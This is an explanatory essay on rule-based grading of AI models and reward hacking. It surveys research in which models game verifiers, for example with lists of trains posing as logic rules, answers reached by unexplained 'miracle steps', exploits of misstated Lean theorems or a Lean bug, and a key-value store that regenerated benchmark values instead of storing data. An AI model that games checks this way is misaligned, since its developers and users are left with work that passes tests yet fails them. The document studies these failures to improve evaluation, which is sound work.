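A rubric item such as "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours" is narrow, but a judge model still has to decide whether the answer meets it. All the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues counted arose at that step. Under objective rules, a program does this step instead. When a program compares two numbers, the tone and layout of the surrounding text don't affect the result.

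### Four rules that a program can apply

Answer matching suits tasks with one known answer. The model writes its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, and a program extracts it and compares it with the stored answer. The rest of the response has no effect on the score.

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, has two sets of tests for each issue. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second set passes beforehand and should still pass afterwards, which guards against damage to unrelated features. The agent gets the code and a description of the issue, but not the tests.

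When an agent acts through websites or other software, a program can inspect the final state of that software. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, which checks that an order exists in the shop's records because a confirmation page alone is weak evidence that the order was placed. OSWorld extends this to a whole computer by inspecting files, settings and databases after the agent has finished.

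Formal proof is the strictest of these rules. The model writes its proof in Lean, a language that makes every step explicit enough for a small program, Lean's kernel, to check. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, and the other four models produced no accepted proof in 272 attempts. (Across all attempts, including some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five.) Nobody had to referee the failures, whereas the second round of First Proof, which accepts ordinary written proofs, needed a pool of thirty expert referees for 39 submissions.

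In a January 2025 paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek described using objective rules to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of its reasoning model R1. The rules matched answers for mathematics, ran test cases for code, and checked the format of the response. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. For the finished R1, it used reward models to grade general requests that no rule covered.

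Later findings support DeepSeek's worry about learned graders. In a training run, the judge model accepted the single word "Solution", whereas an answer-matching program would have found no answer to compare. But a fixed rule can also reward the wrong thing. HorizonMath, a benchmark of mostly unsolved problems, sometimes asks for an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians know only numerically, and a program accepts a formula if its value matches to many digits. A model could pass by submitting the digits themselves. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the benchmark therefore uses a judge model to reject hard-coded constants, so it still depends partly on a grader that can be persuaded.

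### A list of trains in place of a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found models doing something similar with logic puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and travels east, and train 1 has a blue car and travels west. The model must find a short logical rule for what makes a train eastbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

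The check applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting directions with the right ones. This lets the check accept equivalent wordings of a rule, which can be too numerous for a program to compare with a reference answer. But the response "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound" also passes because it produces the right directions, even though it contains no rule and would be useless for a new train.

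Helff and colleagues expose such lists by testing the same answer on a second copy of the puzzle, in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the copy has no train 0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The method needs only the model's output, so outsiders can apply it to models whose reasoning and internal workings are hidden.

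The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. In the selected results below, a puzzle counts as solved only if the answer remains correct after renaming.

| Model | Hardest tier: solved | Hardest tier: shortcuts | All tiers: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
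| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

(For GPT-5-mini at high effort, the counts for the separate tiers add up to 83, one fewer than the total that Helff and colleagues give.)

More reasoning led GPT-5-mini to more shortcuts, but also to many more real solutions. In the hardest tier, none of its accepted answers were hacked at low effort, compared with about 24 percent at medium effort and 35 percent at high effort. About 96 percent of GPT-5-nano's accepted answers were hacked. The original check accepted roughly 77 percent of GPT-5-nano's answers and 50 percent of GPT-5's, so judging by that check alone, GPT-5-nano would have seemed much better at these puzzles.

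Some shortcuts were plain lists. GPT-5 also produced a version disguised as a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it contains this particular car, or that one, and so on through the cars of the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the puzzle required a rule, and this is as close as a list can get to the form of one. Renaming exposed the disguised version, which a ban on plain lists would have missed.

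None of the models that the researchers class as trained without RLVR took a shortcut. This comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models, so their classification is presumed, and because the model families also differ in size, data and ability. Two of the three Olmo models also took no shortcuts, despite RLVR training. A more informative comparison is between Olmo-3 32B, which took none, and Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer and took 13.

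A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one for passing the original check and the other for passing the renamed one. Under the original check, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. Under the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Changing the check removed the incentive to write lists, at least for one small model and one kind of puzzle.

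Renaming the trains works here because the right answer cannot depend on their names, but it would not catch every way of avoiding the task. A model could list the exact combination of cars on each eastbound train, and that list would still pass after renaming because the cars keep their properties. Testing the answer on trains that were not in the puzzle would be more likely to catch this.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

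On the train puzzles, the accepted answer was worthless, but in mathematics a model can give the right answer without having solved the problem. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards only for final answers. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive whole number. The model tried two pairs, which failed, and then wrote down the correct pair with no derivation. Answer matching gives this response full marks, even though the model checked the pair only for the number 1, made an algebra mistake, and then declared that there were no other solutions.

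Mang and colleagues call an unexplained jump to a correct result a miracle step. Annotators who read the model's correct answers recorded 131 flaws of six kinds, 21 of them miracle steps. The flaws vary in seriousness. The most common kind, with 34 cases, was a step that relied on a condition the model had not verified, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. In other cases, a nonsensical method happened to give the right answer, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

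To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer immediately, without reasoning, and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of the problems with other flaws. They conclude that the model had probably memorised some answers from its earlier training data. If the model can recall an answer, rewarding that answer also rewards whatever text it wrote before it.

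Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On a set of 32 problems, they did so in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. One should expect lower rates in general, because the researchers had picked problems on which their small model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered correctly.

Their remedy was a judge model that scores the whole solution against a rubric for that problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, they measured the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and soundly reasoned. That share was 26.7 percent after training on final answers and 62.6 percent after training with the rubric, and miracle steps fell by 71 percent. On a further 21.3 percent of problems, the rubric-trained model still reached the right answer only by unsound reasoning.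 This method also brings back a grader that has to read and interpret, along with the weaknesses of such graders.

Whether a miracle step is reward hacking depends on the intended task. A correct number, however the model found it, is enough for an engineer who needs only that number, but not for a student who wants to learn the method or a developer who hopes the model will do as well on problems with no published answers.

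### Code that passes its tests

Tests check a program's behaviour on selected inputs, while a project's maintainers have to keep working with the code itself. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. They decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

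The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent of them. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent. After the adjustment, the maintainers' pass rate was still 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. A more lenient standard, which counted any patch at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, gave much the same result.

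Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests were wrong to accept them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests did not check style, so the agents had little reason to attend to it. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

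Tests also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark before counting any faults in the unaudited tasks.

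In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a tool read Python's type annotations when drawing diagrams. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed before any test could run. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

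A pass on a faulty test like these can be a sign that the model relied on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid work for only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and those tasks are more likely to have faulty tests. OpenAI's engineers also asked whether a test would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge particular patches, which is a higher standard.

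OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too lax. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks was tests that let incomplete work pass, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent. Programmers on real projects had written the tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions that the agent never sees.

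### Proofs of the wrong statement

A program with a formal proof of correctness cannot fail on any input its specification covers, including inputs nobody tested. Every step of the proof must also be justified. But the proof checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone has to translate the problem into that statement, and the checker cannot check whether the two match.

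In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their automated checkers raised 4,833 warnings and produced certificates, such as a counterexample to the theorem, for 398 faults. The audit counted several versions of the same benchmark separately, so these figures are not error rates. Half of the certified faults concerned axioms in one benchmark. If a problem file assumes a claim as an axiom, a model can prove the claim by citing the axiom.

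Some misstated theorems are trivial to prove. In an early version of one CombiBench problem, N was meant to be the smallest period of a sequence, so the statement assumed that no number below N was a period. In Lean, zero counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by zero leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the assumption, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a short proof could ignore the intended mathematics. Other statements leave out part of the problem. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and the conditions under which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version omitted the equality conditions.

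Other misstated theorems are false, often because Lean's conventions differ from those on paper. Every operation in Lean must return a value, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Problem B3 of the 2017 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. One Lean version has "f 1/2", which Lean parses as half of f(1). *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cooperating provers that can return a machine-checked disproof when a target is false.

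The two kinds of mistake push scores in opposite directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried two provers on 20 statements with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. The provers did worse on the repaired version of a benchmark than on the original, which contained weakened statements. A plausible overall score can therefore include both undeserved passes and impossible tasks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an earlier review of a single benchmark, also found 16 unprovable problems alongside others with simplified goals.

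The original wording of a research problem may also be unclear. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them in a sentence or two. Number 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. As Adamczewski and Bloom recount, an AI system disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. All three readings are legitimate, and no proof checker can determine which one Erdős meant. The first machine proof of number 728 settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether that was the intended one. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a further proof on 6 January 2026 resolved the problem in full.

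Even people who know a case well can disagree about it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by exploiting a Lean statement of the problem that was weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that statement came from, gives a milder account, in which the statement contained an unintended extra assumption but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it.

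That collection, maintained by Google DeepMind, holds 7,559 statements, and its contributors have corrected 291 that misrepresented the original problem. In at least 83 percent of those, the source was clear and the error came from translating it. People who know both Lean and the mathematics review every new statement. Contributors also prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected, and automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When a prover succeeds, the problem has usually been misstated, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a useful warning if someone reads it before announcing a result.

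Language models can help compare a formal statement with its source, but they are unreliable. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, yet only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. Whether a formal statement captures what a problem means is a soft criterion that requires judgement. Formal proof confines that judgement to a statement of perhaps a few lines, which experts can study before any model tries to satisfy it. This is a large improvement on judging a hundred-page argument. When an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the result.

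The checker must also prevent the solver from swapping the statement for an easier one. Comparator, the program that Adamczewski and Bloom used, requires the submitted theorem and all the definitions it depends on to be identical to a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Less careful set-ups have accepted invalid proofs. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20 let one command report success when the kernel had not verified the theorem, and at least three published solutions by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug.

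Formal specifications of software also leave things out. In Maestro, a program can satisfy its specification by returning the right output, even if it uses the wrong algorithm or runs far too slowly. Li and colleagues therefore added a judge that rejects such programs.

### Correct work that fails the check

An agent can't argue its way past a grader that checks for a fixed result, even when it has found a good solution that the test's designers didn't expect. Claude Opus 4.5 failed an airline customer-service task this way. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy did not allow, and the designers expected the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy let the customer move to a different cabin, where tickets could be changed, so it upgraded the booking and then changed the flights. The agent failed because the final booking records did not match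 the expected ones, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

A human supervisor could have heard the agent's explanation, looked at the policy and changed the verdict. The check could not, but this rigidity also prevents an agent from passing by merely claiming to have changed a booking. If a developer trained a model on this check, the model would learn to refuse such customers. The designers could add the upgraded booking to the list of acceptable outcomes, but only after an agent had found it and somebody had read the failed attempt.

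Wrongful rejections are easy to overlook because a failed attempt looks the same whether the agent or the check was at fault. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. Looking for such failures would not have revealed the flaw in the airline task, because an agent could pass it by refusing.

Specialists writing checks for a handful of problems run into the same trouble. FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate program for each of its unsolved problems, and in July 2026 its organisers withdrew two problems because the programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. When a formal proof is required, a model may find a correct argument and still fail because it cannot express the argument in Lean, or because the argument relies on standard results not yet in Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that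 their scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability for this reason.

How much these rejections matter depends on the use. A mathematician who wants certainty can accept losing some correct arguments, because the model can try again and a false theorem would be worse. Strictness doesn't help a customer when the test rejects a valid way to change their flight. In training, rejecting correct work also removes the reward for doing the task properly, and if a shortcut still passes, it becomes the easier way to score.

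## Why no finite set of rules captures everything that was wanted

When a hard rule accepts bad work, people usually add to it. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains in their puzzles, MBPP+ added tests to the Python exercises, and Krakovna and colleagues listed conditions that would have stopped the robot arm from flipping its brick. Arguments from reinforcement learning theory, economics and software engineering suggest that no number of additions will make a rule complete, except perhaps for narrow tasks. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and some of the stronger claims fail when examined closely.

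### Why a safe proxy is nearly always useless or perfect

Skalse and colleagues also asked how common unhackable proxies are. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, so nothing can raise it. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so it leaves out nothing that matters. Their main theorem is that no other proxy is unhackable if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random.

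The paper's cleaning robot example is consistent with this. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom was unhackable there, although the kitchen was worth just as much, because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. Any gain on the proxy was therefore at least 1, and skipping the kitchen lost at most 1 of true value. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, which scores 0.9 on the proxy and is truly worth 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score by 0.1 but lowers the true value by 0.9.

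The general proof relies on expected reward being linear. For each situation s and action a, let F(s, a) be the number of times that a policy π can expect to take that action in that situation, with later occasions counting for less. These numbers are the policy's visit counts. The total reward is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

a weighted sum in which the reward function R supplies the weights. One can picture each policy as a point, with its visit counts as coordinates, and each reward function as an arrow in the direction in which total reward rises fastest. If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. An agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step. The step is missing only if the arrows agree, apart from differences that no policy could bring about.

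Limiting the agent to good policies does not help, because the theorem holds for any set that contains a policy and all policies sufficiently close to it. Examples include the set of all policies that score within a fixed margin of the best and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

A finite list of policies is different because it may not include the policy that a harmful step would lead to. To find a safe proxy for such a list, Skalse and colleagues treat the true reward as a vector and gradually rotate it until it points the opposite way. When the first pair of policies is about to change order, the two are tied. The reward function at that point ties policies that the true reward separates but reverses none, so it is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

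*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this argument. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, every pair becomes tied at the same moment and the resulting proxy is trivial. The simplest case is a list of two policies, which any reward function must rank correctly, rank in reverse or tie. The theorem therefore requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line, a condition that most longer lists meet easily.

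A language model's policy is a set of probabilities that training adjusts in small steps, so it is much closer to the stochastic case than to the finite one. But the harmful step may be tiny, or training may be unable to reach it, and the definition also counts disagreements that nobody would worry about. For example, some elaborate policy could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. Clean dishes are therefore a hackable proxy for human welfare, though this is no reason to distrust an agent that learns to wash dishes.

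### Staying close to the behaviour people had in mind

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a weaker standard that is closer to how people choose proxies. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. A proxy meets the standard if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

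Average speed, the proxy in the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, fits this description well. In normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. This no longer holds when a car stops for good on a slip road. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so such cases barely affect the correlation, but optimising for average speed led the agent to do it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

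gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from that of the base policy. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If the same rise required a χ² of 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25.

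The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for χ² from the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in several simulations, including one where the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The true reward was the patient's health, but the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on individual actions | −73.4 |
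| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The kind of KL penalty that developers use in human-feedback training did not improve on the base policy. One slightly smaller dose is a small change in a single action, but many of them together take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The choice of penalty mattered much less for a language model that answers single requests. Both penalties kept the true score slightly above the base policy's, whereas training without a penalty nearly halved it.

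These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and picking it required the true reward, which a developer would not have. Still, the result suggests that an incomplete rule can be useful as long as the agent stays near the behaviour for which people chose the rule. But the penalty applies to all unusual behaviour, including unusual solutions that the developer may have hoped for.

### Effort goes where the check looks

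Economists met the same difficulty with human workers. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured duties draws effort away from the others. One of their examples was teachers whose pay depends on test scores. They showed that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus that rewards only part of the job. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI agents.

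In this version, the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. More effort improves a quality, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

- measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true value, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the check, rather than the real goal, drives the agent.

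Take a report with two qualities, a readable layout and accurate figures, each worth 1. The agent has one unit of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is half and half, for a total of √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. Now suppose that the check measures only the layout, with r = 1 and λ = 0.8. The effective weights are 1 for layout and 0.2 for accuracy, so the agent maximises

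√e₁ + 0.2 · √e₂, where e₁ + e₂ = 1.

The agent maximizes this sum when a little extra effort would add the same amount wherever it was spent, which makes effort proportional to the square of the weight. Layout and accuracy therefore get effort in the ratio 1 to 0.04, or about 0.96 and 0.04 of the total. The total value falls to 0.98 + 0.20, or 1.18, but the layout score rises from 0.71 to 0.98, so the check shows a clear improvement.

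Wang and Huang prove that whenever a check leaves out at least one quality and has some influence on the agent, the agent does not split its effort in the best way and the total value is lower. A measured quality can also suffer if the reward gives it too little weight for its worth. Rubrics that put about 90 percent of their weight on including things fit this pattern.

In the two-quality example, measuring neither quality would restore the ideal split, because both effective weights would be 0.2. This result depends on the assumption that the agent always spends its whole effort budget, so it isn't a reason to abandon checks. It does fit Holmström and Milgrom's point about fixed wages, that a strong incentive on part of a job can be worse than a weak one on all of it.

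### Does coverage fall to zero as agents get more tools?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem must get worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. So does each pair of tools that affect each other, since the agent might, for example, paste the wrong search result into an email. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

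T + α · T(T − 1)/2,

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair does, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. A team that can afford five checks per tool covers 91 percent of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10 percent with 100. Unless spending on checks grows with the square of the number of tools, coverage tends towards zero.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on its assumptions, one of which is that α stays constant as the developer adds tools. Wang and Huang defend this by arguing that tools which never interacted would be no more useful together than apart, but that shows only that some tools interact. If each new tool works with only a few others, α shrinks, the number of qualities grows in proportion to T, and five checks per tool may always be enough.

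One check on an outcome often covers many qualities, so it is also wrong to assume that each needs its own. The right reservation appears in an airline's database only if the agent found the flight, filled in the form and completed the booking. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however much the grader considers, and leaves every other dimension uncontrolled. But a score equal to the total true value would also be a single number, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wanted. The score only has to drop when a quality drops, and a check can achieve that for many qualities without reporting on each one.

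Even if coverage approached zero, the harm would not have to keep growing. Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of hacking increases without bound, but that conclusion requires the loss to rise steadily as coverage falls, which their main theorem does not establish. The square-root example shows that the loss does not always rise this way. The table extends the example to a large number of equally valuable qualities, still with λ = 0.8. In the middle column, each measured quality keeps its effective weight of 1. In the right-hand column, the total reward stays the same, so each measured quality gets a larger share when the check measures fewer qualities.

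| Share of qualities measured | Value lost, weight per quality fixed | Value lost, total reward fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 17% | 22% |
| 1 in 6 | 25% | 51% |
| 1 in 20 | 19% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 88% |

With fixed weights, the loss peaks at about a quarter and then shrinks because the agent can no longer put most of its effort into the few measured qualities, but with a fixed total reward, the loss climbs towards 100 percent. The danger therefore comes from combining narrow checks with strong incentives, and the number of unmeasured qualities is not enough to predict it. Wang and Huang suggest a direct test, giving the same model more tools and seeing whether the unmeasured qualities get worse, but they leave this to future work.

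### Three gaps, and a database that stored nothing

A developer who has to repair a check also needs to know where the missing condition belongs. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish three gaps in the checking of software:

- The **requirement gap** is the difference between what people want and what the written requirements state.
- The **model gap** is the difference between the real world and the environment that the check assumes or simulates, including its test data.
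- The **evaluation gap** is a failure to enforce the written requirements even within that assumed environment, usually because the tests do not cover every case.

A formal proof can close only the evaluation gap, since it takes the requirements and the assumed environment as given.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that had to spread work evenly among the "experts" of a language model, the parts that each process some of its input. The program improved its score by sending some experts no work. This is only a requirement gap, because the written objective did not require every expert to get some work.

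*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed of one store jumped roughly sixfold. A reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was meant to look values up. The agent had noticed that the benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed, so its program kept only 16 bytes per key and recalculated the value on each request. The returned values were all correct and the program passed the tests, but it would have lost any data a real customer stored in it.

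Krentsel and colleagues attribute this to both a model gap and a requirement gap. The model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. The requirement gap was that the requirements did not include keeping whatever values clients supply, because nobody had thought it necessary to write that down. The requirement gap is doubtful, because an example of the written requirements in Liu and colleagues' paper already specifies that a read returns the last value written. If the agent had the same line, its program broke the requirements, since it would return the wrong data for any value from outside the benchmark. Unpredictable test values would then have been enough to expose the problem, and adding a requirement about storage without changing the test values would not have helped.

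The line about the last value written is one short rule, yet it covers every key and value that anyone could store. This also shows that having a finite number of rules is not in itself the obstacle.

Liu and colleagues also describe a clearer requirement gap. They gave an agent a memory limit of 8 GB, and its first working store took up all 8 GB before doing anything, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The human author had assumed any sensible program would leave some memory free. After the team added a field for spare memory, the agent left about 15 percent free.

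In another run, the agent skipped the hash function, which normally decides where in memory each key goes, and used the key itself as the position. This worked only because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers. Liu and colleagues class this as a hack. They add, however, that if a customer's keys really are like that, the task description should include that fact and the agent should be free to exploit it, which would make the same code a good optimisation.

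Krentsel and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for cases where optimisation selects a faulty program because it benefits from a requirement gap or a model gap. Suppose an agent speeds up a program by removing a lock that keeps two processes from changing the same data at once. This is reward hacking if the assumed environment leaves out the conditions under which the processes would collide. If the environment includes those conditions but the tests miss the collision, it is an evaluation gap instead. The usual definition of reward hacking covers both cases.

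### What nobody can certify

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. People can often judge a result without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Sometimes they discover what they want only when something happens, such as an agent paying out its first refund of over a thousand dollars without asking anyone. Past judgements don't determine the rule either, because two rules can agree on every past case and differ on the next. Adding detail to a simulation doesn't remove the problem, since somebody still has to find out what it leaves out.

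Small errors in a simulation can matter a great deal on long tasks. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the theorem about hackable rewards. If an agent can adjust its probabilities freely, and a simulator does not put all policies in the same order as reality, then some policy looks better than another in the simulator and is worse in reality. (Simulators in which every policy scores the same are again an exception.)

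The paper also gives a limit on the size of such reversals. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.1 percentage points. Over about 10 steps, if one policy beats another in the simulator by more than 0.9 percent of the maximum total reward, it cannot lose to the other by more than that in reality. Over about 100 steps, the limit is 9 percent. A test environment that is accurate enough for a short task may therefore be too inaccurate for a long one.

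The argument about certification concerns what people can know. A set of requirements might be complete even if nobody can prove it. For some narrow tasks, people can prove it. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a program can check the sum for each. If correct sums are all that anyone wants, the requirement is complete and the program can fully verify it, but checking sums is not enough if the circuit must also stay cool or work quickly.

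Speeding up an existing program falls somewhere in between. The old program reflects many decisions that a written specification would leave out, and a test can compare the new program with it case by case. But the old program may also contain mistakes, and the comparison covers only the cases that someone runs.

### Rules written beforehand and standards applied afterwards

Lawmakers have long had to choose between precise and vague wording. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, with standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. On his account, lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts work out much of what a standard requires afterwards, case by case. Because rules take more work to write but less to apply, they tend to suit common behaviour, while standards tend to suit behaviour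 that is rare and varied.

The same debate includes an argument against relying on precise rules. People who know exactly what a rule forbids can stop just short of it or look for a loophole, while a court applying a vague standard can respond to a trick that nobody foresaw. Courts sometimes do this even with a detailed rule. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had set up a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within days, so that the transfer matched the statutory wording for a corporate reorganisation and was taxed less. The US Supreme Court ruled against her because the reorganisation had no business purpose.

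The reviewer of the key-value store did much the same. The program had passed every test, but anyone who knows what a database is for could see it had failed. On this view, the check also needs a soft criterion, such as "would the customer accept this?"

This is a good argument for having someone apply a standard, but a much weaker one for training an agent on it. During training, an agent can do something close to putting a thousand versions of a scheme before the same judge and keeping whichever one wins, which a taxpayer cannot do. A court also hears from both sides and can demand documents, whereas a judge model is often given only what the agent wrote.

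A standard helps only in cases that somebody examines. The reviewer looked at the code because a sixfold gain was hard to believe, and might have accepted a 6 percent gain without looking. Even careful reading can miss faults. In another of the stores, Liu and colleagues found a fault that returned corrupted data in 3 of 675 million reads. An automatic test caught it after ten audits of the code had missed it.

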